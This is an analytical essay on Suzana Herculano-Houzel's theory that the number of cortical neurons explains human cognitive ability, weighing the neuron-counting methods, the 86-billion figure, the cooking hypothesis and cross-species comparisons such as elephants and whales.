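# The Human Advantage and the theory that intelligence tracks cortical neuron number

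## What the book claims and how the neurons were counted

*The Human Advantage* (2016) is a book by the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel about what sets the human brain apart from the brains of other animals. Her answer is a number. The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the forebrain, has about 16 billion neurons, and in her view no other species has as many. She had spent the previous decade counting. With Roberto Lent, a colleague at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, she devised a method quick enough for whole brains, and she and her collaborators then applied it to dozens of mammals. In the book she builds those counts into an argument about human evolution:

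1. Two brains of the same size can hold very different numbers of neurons.
2. Primates fit more neurons into a cortex of a given size than other mammals do.
3. The human brain follows the primate rule. It has roughly the number of neurons one would predict for a primate brain of its mass.
4. Because it is also the largest primate brain, its cortex holds more neurons than the cortex of any other animal.
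5. Neurons are expensive to feed, and a raw diet in the wild could not have supported so many. Cooking supplied the energy.
6. The number of cortical neurons is the simplest explanation of human cognitive abilities.

Counting neurons can settle the claims up to the ranking of the human cortex, but the last claim also needs evidence that animals with more cortical neurons are more capable. Herculano-Houzel does not think that neurons are enough on their own. In *Lessons from Making Brain Soup*, an article for Scientific American, she distinguishes capabilities from abilities: people have probably had their 16 billion cortical neurons for at least 200,000 years, while writing and science are recent and depend on learning and cultural transmission.

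### Brain size and the encephalization quotient

The theory is a rival to two older measures of intelligence. One is brain size, which would rank elephants above people, since an African elephant's brain weighs about 4.2 kg and a human brain about 1.5 kg. Cows and chimpanzees also both have brains of about 400 g, as Herculano-Houzel notes in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), yet they behave very differently.

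The usual solution was the encephalization quotient, a species' brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. Humans have a quotient between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal, when the expected mass is based on mammals in general, and a little over 3 when it is based on monkeys and apes alone.

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, raised several objections to the encephalization quotient. Capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas, but gorillas outperform them on cognitive tests. It is also unclear why brain mass in excess of the body's needs should matter more than total brain mass. And the expected brain mass depends heavily on which species are used to calculate it. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, calculated it for a 70 kg primate. The result is 1,247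 g, not far below the human average, if great apes are left out of the baseline, but only 557 g if they are included, which makes humans look extraordinary again.

Herculano-Houzel prefers the baseline without great apes and suggests that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies for their brains. That is possible, but excluding our closest relatives is also a choice. Because the result changes with the baseline, it is better evidence that the quotient is unstable than that humans are typical.

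### The isotropic fractionator

Each brain cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei amounts to counting cells. The isotropic fractionator is a method for freeing the nuclei from the tissue and spreading them evenly through a liquid. Azevedo and colleagues first hardened the brains in paraformaldehyde so that the nuclei would survive the rest of the procedure. They cut each brain into cerebral cortex, cerebellum and remaining parts, and ground the pieces in glass tubes with a detergent solution that dissolves cell membranes but leaves nuclei whole. They then shook the suspension vigorously to make it uniform, or "isotropic".

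The researcher then adds DAPI, a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA and makes every nucleus visible, puts small samples of the liquid into a counting chamber, a slide that holds a known volume, and counts the nuclei under a microscope. Multiplying the density of nuclei by the total volume of liquid gives the number of cells. To find how many are neurons, the researcher treats another sample with an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons and of no glial cells (the brain's supporting cells), and measures the share of labeled nuclei among at least 500.

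In an invented example, 100 nanolitres of the suspension contain 100 nuclei, which is a million per millilitre. If the whole suspension is 200 millilitres, the tissue had 200 million cells. If 30% of the nuclei carry the NeuN label, 60 million of those cells were neurons. Processing a whole human brain took four to six weeks.

NeuN does not label some kinds of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and the cells of the inferior olive in the brainstem. These are few compared with the billions of small neurons it does label. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that even if every cell outside the cortex and cerebellum were an unlabelled neuron, the error would be only 5% of all brain cells.

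In stereology, the older technique, researchers slice and stain the tissue, count the cells in small sampled volumes and scale up to the whole structure. This works well where cells are spread fairly evenly, but their density varies enormously between and within brain regions, so a sound estimate for a whole brain takes a great many samples. Stereology does keep the anatomy intact. According to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, a 2026 paper on counting methods, many researchers regard it as the gold standard, whereas grinding up the cortex destroys all information about its layers.

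Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, cite two direct comparisons of the isotropic fractionator with stereology, one by Bahney and von Bartheld and one by Miller and colleagues. Both found that the methods gave similar results. Bahney and von Bartheld later joined Herculano-Houzel in writing *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, but a group that works with stereology came to a similar view. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the group compared its own counts from four Danish brains with those of Azevedo and colleagues, and judged that the fractionator can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly. This is a loose check, because the two sets of counts came from different brains.

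Estimates agree less closely for the human cortex alone. Two earlier stereological studies gave counts of 19 to 23 billion and 21 to 26 billion neurons, while the fractionator gave 16 billion. For the minke whale cortex, the two methods differ by a factor of four, which matters a good deal for ranking species.

### The human figures

Before 2009, textbooks commonly said the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells. In 2007, Herculano-Houzel and Lent asked senior neuroscientists for the original source of these numbers, and none could name one. The closest thing to an original source was a 1988 compilation of partial counts by Williams and Herrup, who estimated a total of about 85 billion neurons.

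Azevedo and colleagues counted the cells in the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of non-neurological causes and had no cognitive impairment. The brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells, which refuted the claim that glial cells outnumber neurons ten to one.

| Part of the brain | Share of brain mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% |
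| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% |
| Remaining parts | about 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% |

Four fifths of human neurons therefore sit in the cerebellum, the small, densely packed structure at the back of the brain. The famous 86 billion is mostly a fact about the cerebellum, and the theory depends on the 16 billion. (In these counts "cortex" usually includes the hippocampus.)

### Neuronal scaling rules

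Herculano-Houzel's case that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain rests on neuronal scaling rules. A neuronal scaling rule is a power law, fitted across the species of a group, that relates the mass of a brain or brain part to its number of neurons:

M = c × N^a

M is mass, N is the number of neurons, and c and a are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The exponent a determines how fast mass grows with neuron number. If a is 1, a brain with ten times the neurons weighs ten times as much. If a is greater than 1, mass grows faster than neuron number, so larger brains have more tissue per neuron on average and a lower neuronal density (neurons per milligram).

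*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent fits to whole brains. Brain mass scales as the number of neurons raised to the power 1.291 in non-primate mammals and 1.130 in primates. A brain with ten times the neurons is therefore about 19.5 times heavier in a non-primate, but about 13.5 times heavier in a primate. As brains get larger, primates have increasingly more neurons than non-primates with brains of the same mass.

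A capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than a capybara, a giant rodent (52 g versus 75 g), but more than twice as many neurons (3.7 billion versus 1.6 billion). The monkey's cortex has about 1.1 billion neurons, compared with about 0.3 billion in the capybara's.

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh 35 kg. That is about four times the weight of the largest known whale brain and probably more than any body could sustain. A rodent brain the size of a human one would have only 12 billion neurons, a seventh as many as a human brain has.

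Those results depend heavily on the exponent she had at the time, 1.550, which came from rodents alone. The largest of those rodents, the capybara, has less than a fiftieth of the 86 billion neurons in question, and a modest change in the exponent makes a large difference over so long an extrapolation. The equations that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fitted to a far wider range of mammals give a non-primate brain with 86 billion neurons a mass of roughly 6 kg, or 9 kg on their separate fit for even-toed hoofed mammals. Whales have brains of that size. By the same equations, a non-primate brain of 1.5 kg would have about 21 to 29 billion neurons, so the primate advantage shrinks from sevenfold to three- or fourfold.

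The cortex is another matter, and the theory is about the cortex.

| Fit | Exponent, non-primates | Mass for 10 times the neurons | Exponent, primates | Mass for 10 times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, Herculano-Houzel 2009 (rodents only) | 1.550 | 35 times | 1.056 | 11 times |
| Whole brain, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues 2025 | 1.291 | 19.5 times | 1.130 | 13.5 times |
| Cortex, Herculano-Houzel 2009 (rodents only) | 1.744 | 55 times | 1.077 | 12 times |
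| Cortex, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues 2014 | 1.688 | 49 times | 1.087 | 12 times |

Adding more kinds of mammal barely changed the cortical exponents. In the 2009 calculation, a rodent cortex of 1.15 kg would hold about 2 billion neurons. Scaled up with the 2014 exponent to the human count of 16 billion, the rodent cortex alone would weigh close to 40 kg, compared with 1.2 kg for the human cortex. The 35 kg brain was an artefact of a narrow sample, but the claim that primates pack far more neurons into a large cortex still holds without it.

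Azevedo and colleagues used the primate rule to predict that a human brain of 1,508 g would have 94 billion neurons, and they found 86 billion, 8% fewer. They predicted 22.4 billion for the cortex and found 16.3 billion, 27% fewer. They point out that the other primates in their sample deviate from the rule by similar amounts. Still, the rule fits least well for the cortex, the structure the theory emphasizes. These results are not evidence that humans have more cortical neurons than expected for their brain size.

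### The dispute over 86 billion

The human count rests on four men's brains. Alain Goriely, an Oxford mathematician, made this the focus of his critique in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (*Brain*, 2024), which challenged the statistics but not the fractionator. From the published mean, spread and range, he reconstructed the men's totals as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the male average runs from about 73 to 99 billion.

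He then turned to a 2013 study from Lent's group, which had used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment. Their neuron totals ranged from 62.1 to 72.1 billion, with a mean of 67.3 billion. The highest total among the women was below the lowest among the men. If sex, age, brain size and laboratory made no difference, the totals for four men and five women would fail to overlap only about once in 63 times, so the difference between the groups is probably systematic.

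Goriely could not say what caused the difference. The women's brains were lighter than the men's, averaging 1,291 g against 1,509 g, and a simple correction for mass would raise the women's mean to 78.6 billion neurons. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. Age is a weak explanation, because researchers now think the cortex loses few neurons in healthy ageing. Small, unnoticed differences in dissection or handling might have affected the counts.

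Lent replied in the same journal in 2025, as did Christopher von Bartheld, who had helped to check the fractionator against stereology. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), Lent defended the figure and stressed how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death, though he too recommended using such estimates with caution. According to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism that is sympathetic to the theory, von Bartheld conceded that it would be absurd to give every human brain exactly 86 billion neurons, but held that rough estimates and ranges are still useful. His position accepts most of what Goriely asked for. The nine brains support an estimate of somewhere between 60 and 100 billion neurons.

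The comparison between species mostly holds despite this. Goriely notes that counts in other animals also rely on small samples, and he objects to building scaling laws on them. But the women's mean is only 22% below the men's, and the difference between primates and other mammals is several times larger. Even the women's mean of 67 billion neurons is twice the 33 billion that Herculano-Houzel predicts for a gorilla. The claim that humans fit the primate scaling rule is weakened more. The 2009 rule predicts about 81 billion neurons for a brain of 1,291 g, and the five women average about 17% fewer.

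The exchange also concerned total neuron counts, which are a poor guide to the cortex because four fifths of the neurons are in the cerebellum. The human lead is smaller in the cortex, where gorillas and orangutans, which come closest among primates, have about half of the 16 billion neurons attributed to humans. A larger study with the isotropic fractionator, covering 43 cognitively healthy people aged 25 to 87, found an average of only about 10.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which excludes the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue. On that figure, humans would still rank first among primates, but with about a quarter more neurons than the next species instead of twice as many.

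## Whether cooking paid for the extra neurons

Herculano-Houzel uses an energy argument to explain why only one primate ended up with 16 billion cortical neurons. The argument has three premises. A neuron uses about the same amount of energy in every species. A primate that eats raw food can take in only so much energy in a day, so a large body and a large number of neurons compete for it. Cooking raised that limit for human ancestors, as the Harvard anthropologist Richard Wrangham had already proposed.

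The argument rests on two claims, that neurons use a lot of energy and that cooking supplied it, and one could be false even if the other is true. Meat or better tools might have supplied the energy, in which case cooking may have had little to do with human evolution. Cooking could also have mattered a great deal even if the energy used per neuron varied between species.

### The cost of a neuron

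Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, combined her neuron counts with published measurements of how fast the brains of awake animals use glucose. She had both for only six species: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. She multiplied glucose use per gram by brain mass, then divided by the number of neurons to get the average glucose use per neuron, which includes the glucose used by supporting glial cells.

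The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, but glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the six species. The average comes to about 6 kcal a day per billion neurons. For a human brain:

86 billion neurons × 6 kcal per billion = 516 kcal a day

Glucose measurements for humans alone give a similar figure, about 485 kcal. On this account, the human brain uses 20% of the body's energy, though it makes up only 2% of the body's mass, simply because it has so many neurons.

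Energy use per neuron varies more between species in the cortex, where the standard deviation is about a third of the mean, than in the whole brain, where it is 13%. The assumption that every neuron uses a fixed amount of energy therefore fits less well in the cortex, the structure the theory is about. A cortical neuron uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as a cerebellar one, so the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex use about 249 kilocalories a day.

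Six species is a small sample, and these six cannot separate the effect of neuron number from that of brain size. The glucose data come from *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (Karbowski, 2007), which compiled them and found that energy use rises with brain volume to the power 0.86. Herculano-Houzel replies that neuron number explains this result, because in her sample neuronal density falls with brain mass at nearly the same rate as energy use per gram does. Since the two rates are so similar, the data also fit Karbowski's description in terms of brain volume.

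A better test would compare brains of similar size with different numbers of neurons, such as the capuchin's and the capybara's. If each neuron uses a fixed amount of energy, the capuchin's smaller brain should use more than twice as much energy as the capybara's. If energy use depends on brain volume instead, the capuchin's should use about a quarter less. The sample included neither animal and no other pair that would allow the same comparison.

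Herculano-Houzel has since shifted her emphasis to blood supply. She and her colleagues argue that it limits how much energy neurons can use, whereas the usual view is that supply adjusts to neurons' needs. If they are right, a neuron's measured energy use partly reflects the capillaries around it and is a less certain guide to how much energy it needs.

### Feeding time as a limit

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, converted the cost of neurons into hours of eating:

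1. They estimated the body's daily energy need with Kleiber's law, a standard formula: 70 × M^0.75 kcal, where M is body mass in kilograms.
2. For 11 nonhuman primates, they divided that need by the hours each species spends feeding. This gave an energy intake per hour, which they fitted with the curve 25.352 × M^0.526.
3. They added 6 kcal a day for every billion neurons in the brain.
4. They set intake equal to cost.

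With N as the number of neurons in billions, the daily feeding time H is then:

H = (70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N) / (25.352 × M^0.526)

A primate's bodily energy needs grow faster with mass than its hourly intake does, so doubling its mass adds about 17% to its feeding time, even before the brain is included. A 70 kg human needs about 1,690 kcal a day for the body and 516 kcal for the brain, and takes in 237 kcal per hour of eating. That requires about 9.3 hours of eating a day, including a little over two for the brain.

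| Species | Daily feeding hours on raw food |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.8 |
| Orangutan | 7.2 |
| Gorilla | 8.8 (7.8 observed) |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, *Paranthropus boisei*, *Homo habilis* (33 to 40 billion neurons) | 7.3 to 7.5 |
| *Homo erectus* (62 billion) | more than 8 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals, modern humans (76 to 86 billion) | more than 9 |

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel put the sustainable limit at about eight hours of feeding a day. Gorillas average a little less than that, though they sometimes reach ten, and orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce. The two researchers conclude that a raw diet was unlikely to be enough from *Homo erectus* onward.

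The model matches chimpanzees and orangutans well partly because its intake curve was fitted to the feeding hours of living primates. It fits gorillas badly. According to the model, an ape that eats for eight hours a day can weigh at most 115.5 kg, even if its brain uses no energy. The gorillas in the data weigh 124.7 kg and eat for 7.8 hours. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel take this as a sign that gorillas live at the edge of what is possible. It could also mean that the curve is wrong by about an hour for large primates, and the model puts modern humans over the eight-hour limit by not much more than that.

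### Why great apes are the exception

In most primates, brain mass rises roughly in proportion to body mass. Great apes have much smaller brains than this predicts, at 0.4% to 0.6% of body mass, whereas the human figure of 2% is common among primates. Herculano-Houzel therefore argues that great apes are the exception, because they grew large bodies and could not get enough energy to support a matching number of neurons. A gorilla with a brain of 2% of its body mass would need another 122 billion neurons. These would use 733 kcal a day, and the gorilla would have to feed for an extra 2 hours and 12 minutes in a day that is already nearly full.

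If this is right, it gives an independent reason to leave great apes out when calculating how large a human brain should be. But Karin Isler, who studies brain evolution at the University of Zurich, objected in National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?* that the argument rests mainly on the gorilla, since the females of the other great apes are smaller than women. Gorillas also eat a lot of leaves, which yield little energy for the time spent eating.

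The model's equation supports her. One more hour of feeding a day would give a 50 kg ape about 200 kcal, enough for 33 billion more neurons, which is more than an orangutan has in its brain. Chimpanzees feed for 6.8 hours a day, so they could add that hour and still feed for no longer than gorillas do. Unless chimpanzees have a lower limit on feeding time than gorillas, feeding time does not explain why chimpanzees' brains are small.

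### The brown bear's cortex

Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, looked for a similar trade-off in carnivores. Large predators spend a great deal of energy on hunting and often fail, so they might struggle to afford neurons. The team, which included Herculano-Houzel, used the isotropic fractionator on eight species, with one or two animals of each. These are six of them:

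| Species | Cortex mass | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 24 g | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 24 g | 438 million |
| Dog | 65 g | 528 million |
| Striped hyena | 67 g | 495 million |
| Lion | 140 g | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 222 g | 251 million |

The bear's cortex is nine times as heavy as the cat's but has the same number of neurons. The bear's whole brain has 9.6 billion neurons, the most of any species in the study, and nearly all of them are in the cerebellum.

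Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suggest that a very large body uses so much energy that too little is left for cortical neurons. These neurons use more energy than any others in the brain, so having fewer of them saves the most. The team also considered whether hibernation directly caused the low neuron count. They thought this unlikely because hibernating bears keep their muscle and bone, but the team had no brain samples from before and after hibernation to compare.

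The result comes from a single bear, which lived in the Copenhagen Zoo and was presumably well fed. A food shortage during its life is therefore an unlikely cause, and the reduction would have to be evolved.

The energy saved also looks too small to matter. If the bear followed the same scaling rule as the cat, its cortex would have about a billion neurons. At Herculano-Houzel's rate for cortical neurons, the missing 750 million would use about 12 kcal a day, while a 350 kg bear needs about 5,700 kcal a day at rest, according to Kleiber's law. It is hard to see why bears would have evolved to lose three quarters of their cortical neurons to save 0.2% of their resting energy use. The bear's low count is surprising if a large cortex is expected to have many neurons, but it is weak evidence that energy limits their number.

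### Other sources of energy

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, accept the energy figure of 6 kcal per billion neurons but reject the feeding-time model. They point out that its intake curve comes from primates that eat mostly fruit and leaves, whereas early humans also ate meat and seeds. Their own model treats hourly intake as independent of body mass and raises the body's energy needs by about half to allow for physical activity. They conclude that five or six hours of foraging a day would have been enough to live on raw food.

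The result depends on the hourly intake. With their figures, a 70 kg human who obtains 500 kcal per hour needs about six hours of feeding a day. At the earlier model's 237 kcal per hour, the same person would need almost 13.

Cornélio and colleagues argue for a high intake by citing modern hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari and Tanzania, who forage for three to five hours a day and obtain 430 to 1,000 kcal per hour. But these people cook their food and have far better tools than *Homo erectus* had, and time spent foraging is not the same as time spent chewing. Their foraging returns therefore do not show how much energy an early human could have got from raw food.

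Cornélio and colleagues also tested whether cooking adds energy. Wrangham and two colleagues had reported in 2011 that mice gained more from cooked meat and tubers than from raw. Cornélio's team repeated the meat experiment, feeding mice either raw or roasted beef for four days. The two groups' weights changed by similar amounts, although the mice on cooked meat ate more of it. This is evidence against an energy gain from cooking meat, but the team did not test tubers. The feeding model is also about time, and a mouse's weight can't show how much chewing time cooking would save a primate.

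Stone tools could have saved some of that time without fire. Cornélio and colleagues cite experiments by Zink and Lieberman in which meat and tubers required less chewing after being processed with early Stone Age techniques. *A model for brain life history evolution*, a mathematical study from 2017, concludes that processing food with tools or by cooking could have been enough for substantial brain growth. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* (2023) proposes fermentation as another way to process food without fire.

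Isler suggested that animal protein and fat may have been enough on their own. Wrangham doubts that raw animal food could have supplied the energy, but he told National Geographic that settling the question would require estimating how quickly primates can digest it.

Human metabolism may differ too. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a 2013 review, held that the large human brain does not come with a higher resting metabolic rate. Herman Pontzer and colleagues later found that people use more energy per day than other great apes of the same size. A faster metabolism could explain how humans support a large brain without shrinking other organs, but people still had to get more food to supply the energy.

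The 2013 review also reports that the brain takes 20% to 25% of resting energy in adults, but 44% in five-year-olds and about 87% in newborns. A model of a lone adult leaves out this higher demand in children. Since the demand is greatest in those who cannot feed themselves, how much food mothers and other adults could provide may have mattered more than how long any one person could spend eating.

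### The date of fire

If cooking started the growth of the human brain, regular fire use should be at least as old as that growth. *Burn Selection*, a 2026 paper on fire and human evolution, puts the brains of early *Homo erectus* at nearly twice the size of a chimpanzee's by 1.8 million years ago. By 200,000 years ago, human brains were nearly three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Cornélio and colleagues found no strong evidence of controlled fire before about 790,000 years ago, the date of the hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel. In their compilation of fossils, maximum brain volume rises steadily over four million years, with no jump when fire appears. But the lack of early hearths is weak evidence against earlier fire use, because traces of fire are easily lost. Gowlett (2016) notes in *The discovery of fire by humans* that a surprising number of sites from 1.5 million years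 ago onward contain burnt material.

New work at Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa has since pushed the date back. *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago* (Mehra, 2026) reports that researchers found burnt bones and owl pellets about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to have reached. To identify burnt bone, they shone blue light on the pale bones and looked for a red glow. All 32 from the older layer had been burnt.

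That layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. Archaeology's *Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago* (2026) reports that Michael Chazan, one of the researchers, favours 1.7 to 1.8 million years. Nick Ashton of the British Museum stresses how wide the range is. Even the earliest date would not show that *Homo erectus* cooked. The researchers think the species carried natural fire into the cave when it was available, and one of them, Yolanda Fernández-Jalvo, rules out cooking there.

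The oldest evidence of people making fire is much younger, at about 400,000 years old. It comes from a Neanderthal site at Barnham in Suffolk, England, that Ashton and his colleagues reported in 2025. Space Daily's *Flint tools, scorched soil and two pieces of spark-producing pyrite* (2026) describes soil that had been heated repeatedly above 700°C, flint fractured by heat, and two pieces of pyrite, which gives off sparks when struck against flint.

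People can cook without knowing how to light a fire if they can keep one going. But a large brain needs energy every day, and people who depended on lightning for fire would often have had none. The known hearths and the Barnham finds therefore fit the later part of human brain growth much better than the beginning.

The feeding-time model supports the same conclusion. On a raw diet, *Homo erectus* would have needed to feed for a little more than eight hours a day, which is longer than the average gorilla does but less than gorillas sometimes manage. Only the later species would have needed more than nine hours. Cooking may well have helped supply the energy for their last 15 to 25 billion neurons, but there is no good evidence that it did so for the earlier ones.

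## Whether cortical neuron number predicts cognitive ability

The theory's last claim depends on a link between cortical neurons and ability. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, an excerpt from her book published in Nautilus, Herculano-Houzel reasons that because neurons produce cognition, a brain with more of them should be capable of more, whatever its size. She also thinks people differ from other animals only in degree. Chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs, crows shape wire into tools, and magpies move hidden food once onlookers have gone. If she is right, a difference in the number of neurons could account for the differences in ability.

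Herculano-Houzel counts cortical neurons because researchers had long linked abstract reasoning, complex decisions and planning to the cortex, especially its prefrontal part. But the cerebellum works closely with the cortex, and most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one. Because the two numbers rise together, researchers cannot tell from most species which one matters. Herculano-Houzel had proposed the combined number of neurons in both structures as the best correlate of cognitive ability, but she abandoned that idea after counting the neurons in an elephant's brain.

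### The self-control tests

The broadest comparison of species is a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, who tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched an experimenter move it to another, and searching in the old place was an error. In the cylinder task, the animal first learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get the food inside. The experimenters then used a transparent cylinder, and reaching straight for the visible food was an error.

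Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and a species' social group size was not a strong predictor. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Size Matters When it Comes to Animal Self Control*, brain volume relative to body size did not have the same effect, and animals with more varied diets showed more restraint.

MacLean's team measured brain volume rather than neuron number. Herculano-Houzel drew on their results in *Numbers of neurons as biological correlates of cognitive capability* (2017), where she argued that ability correlates with the absolute number of neurons in the cortex, or in its counterpart in birds. Most of the species tested were primates, though, and in primates cortical mass rises almost in proportion to neuron number, so a correlation with one is nearly the same as a correlation with the other. Birds offer a better test because they pack neurons densely. *Bird brains*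 (Chappell, 2016) discusses a later experiment in which birds did as well on a self-control task as primates with much larger brains, which favours neuron number over volume.

The performance of great tits on a self-control test is hard to explain by either brain volume or neuron number. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) found that great tits passed the cylinder task 80% of the time, almost as often as crows and apes. A great tit's brain has only 3% of the volume of a raven's and 0.1% of a chimpanzee's, and densely packed neurons cannot make up for a thousandfold difference in volume.

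The problem may be the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes self-control, giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, from motor self-regulation, holding back a useless movement. The task requires only motor self-regulation. If great tits do well because the task is easy for them, it is a poor measure of intelligence, and the 2014 results are weaker evidence for Herculano-Houzel's theory than they first appear.

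### The elephant

Herculano-Houzel regarded the African elephant as a decisive test. She calculated that an elephant brain would have about 3 billion neurons in the cortex and 21 billion in the cerebellum if it were built like a rodent's, and 62 billion and 159 billion if it were built like a primate's. If the elephant had more neurons than a human, her hypothesis would be wrong.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that an elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cortex. The elephant has about 45 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, perhaps because it needs so many to control its trunk. The count comes from half the brain of one adult male. A 1987 estimate made with a different method was 7 to 8 billion cortical neurons,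 also far below the human number.

From the comparison between elephants and humans, Herculano-Houzel concluded that only cortical neurons limit cognitive ability. The result refuted her earlier proposal, which counted neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. She had a reason to choose the cortex, because she had predicted in 2009 that an elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than a human's. But she ruled out the cerebellum by assuming that people are more capable than elephants, so the comparison cannot be independent evidence that cortical neurons explain the difference in ability.

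The Asian elephant had the largest brain of any species in the 2014 study but, in Herculano-Houzel's words, "failed miserably" on the self-control tests. A low cortical neuron count explains why it did worse than its brain size would suggest. But if Asian elephants have about as many cortical neurons as African ones, they should still have done better than macaques and baboons, which have 1 to 3 billion. Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants may lack neurons in the prefrontal cortex in particular, or may not have cared about the food. If performance depends on prefrontal neurons, total cortical counts are the wrong comparison, and in 2014 she and her colleagues had no prefrontal counts for these species.

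### The whales

Whales posed a more serious problem for the theory. Researchers using stereology had estimated that the minke whale has about 13 billion cortical neurons, the harbour porpoise 15 billion and the pilot whale more than 37 billion, over twice the human number.

In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014) gave reason to doubt high neuron counts in whales. They used the isotropic fractionator on five even-toed hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales. From the results, they predicted that even a large whale cortex would have fewer neurons than a human one. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested this prediction on a minke whale by dividing the cortex of its right hemisphere into 148 blocks and counting the neurons in each. Doubling the total gave 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, compared with an earlier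 stereological estimate of 12.8 billion. Their count is close to the 3.4 billion predicted for a non-primate cortex of that mass and far below the 35.9 billion predicted for a primate one.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher figure to undersampling. They note that the stereologists examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. They estimate that this was less than one neuron for each of the tiny areas counted, even though neuronal density varies across the cortex.

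Undersampling makes an estimate unreliable, but it alone does not make the estimate four times too high. Counting 215 neurons in randomly placed areas would give a random error of roughly 7%, or somewhat more where neurons cluster. Differences between regions don't explain the gap either, because the stereological figure implies about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, and the densest block in the new study had 4,510.

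Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also note that the two methods gave similar numbers of non-neuronal cells, which suggests that the fractionator counted properly. But this check would miss neurons that failed to take up the neuronal label and were counted as non-neuronal cells. Even 9.6 billion of them would have raised the cortex's count of 133 billion non-neuronal cells by only 7%. The researchers also found unusually few neurons in the brainstem and neighbouring parts, which they link to the whale's lack of limbs, though poor labelling could have the same effect. However, the cerebellum had about as many neurons as expected, and the cortical count closely matched a prediction made years earlier. The lower figure is more likely to be right, though the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

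The recount covers one hemisphere of one minke, a baleen whale. It includes no toothed whales, the group that contains dolphins, porpoises and pilot whales. Of the three stereological estimates, only the pilot whale's was above the human figure. If that estimate is also four times too high, the true number is about 9 billion, similar to a gorilla's. Humans therefore probably still have the most cortical neurons, but a fractionator count of a pilot whale would test this much better.

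In 2024, Kai Caspar, a biologist in Düsseldorf, and his colleagues argued that whales have more cortical neurons than people but are not more intelligent. After the recount, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) withdrew that argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*.

Another difficulty for the theory is that some animals with relatively few cortical neurons may also recognize themselves in mirrors. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues speculated that great apes and elephants can cooperate and recognize themselves in mirrors because they have so many cortical neurons. Dolphins and magpies also appear to recognize themselves. The equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for whales gives a dolphin with a 1.6 kg brain only about 2 billion cortical neurons, within the range of macaques and baboons.

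### Ranking species by their counts

Herculano-Houzel acknowledges that no one has comparable measures of cognitive ability for all the species whose neurons she has counted. She offers a ranking by number of cortical neurons as a prediction, and finds it more sensible than a ranking by brain mass, which puts the giraffe above many primates. However, the ranking by neuron number also places some species oddly.

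| Species | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan, chimpanzee (estimates) | 8 to 9 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 3.2 billion |
| Giraffe (juvenile) | 1.7 billion |
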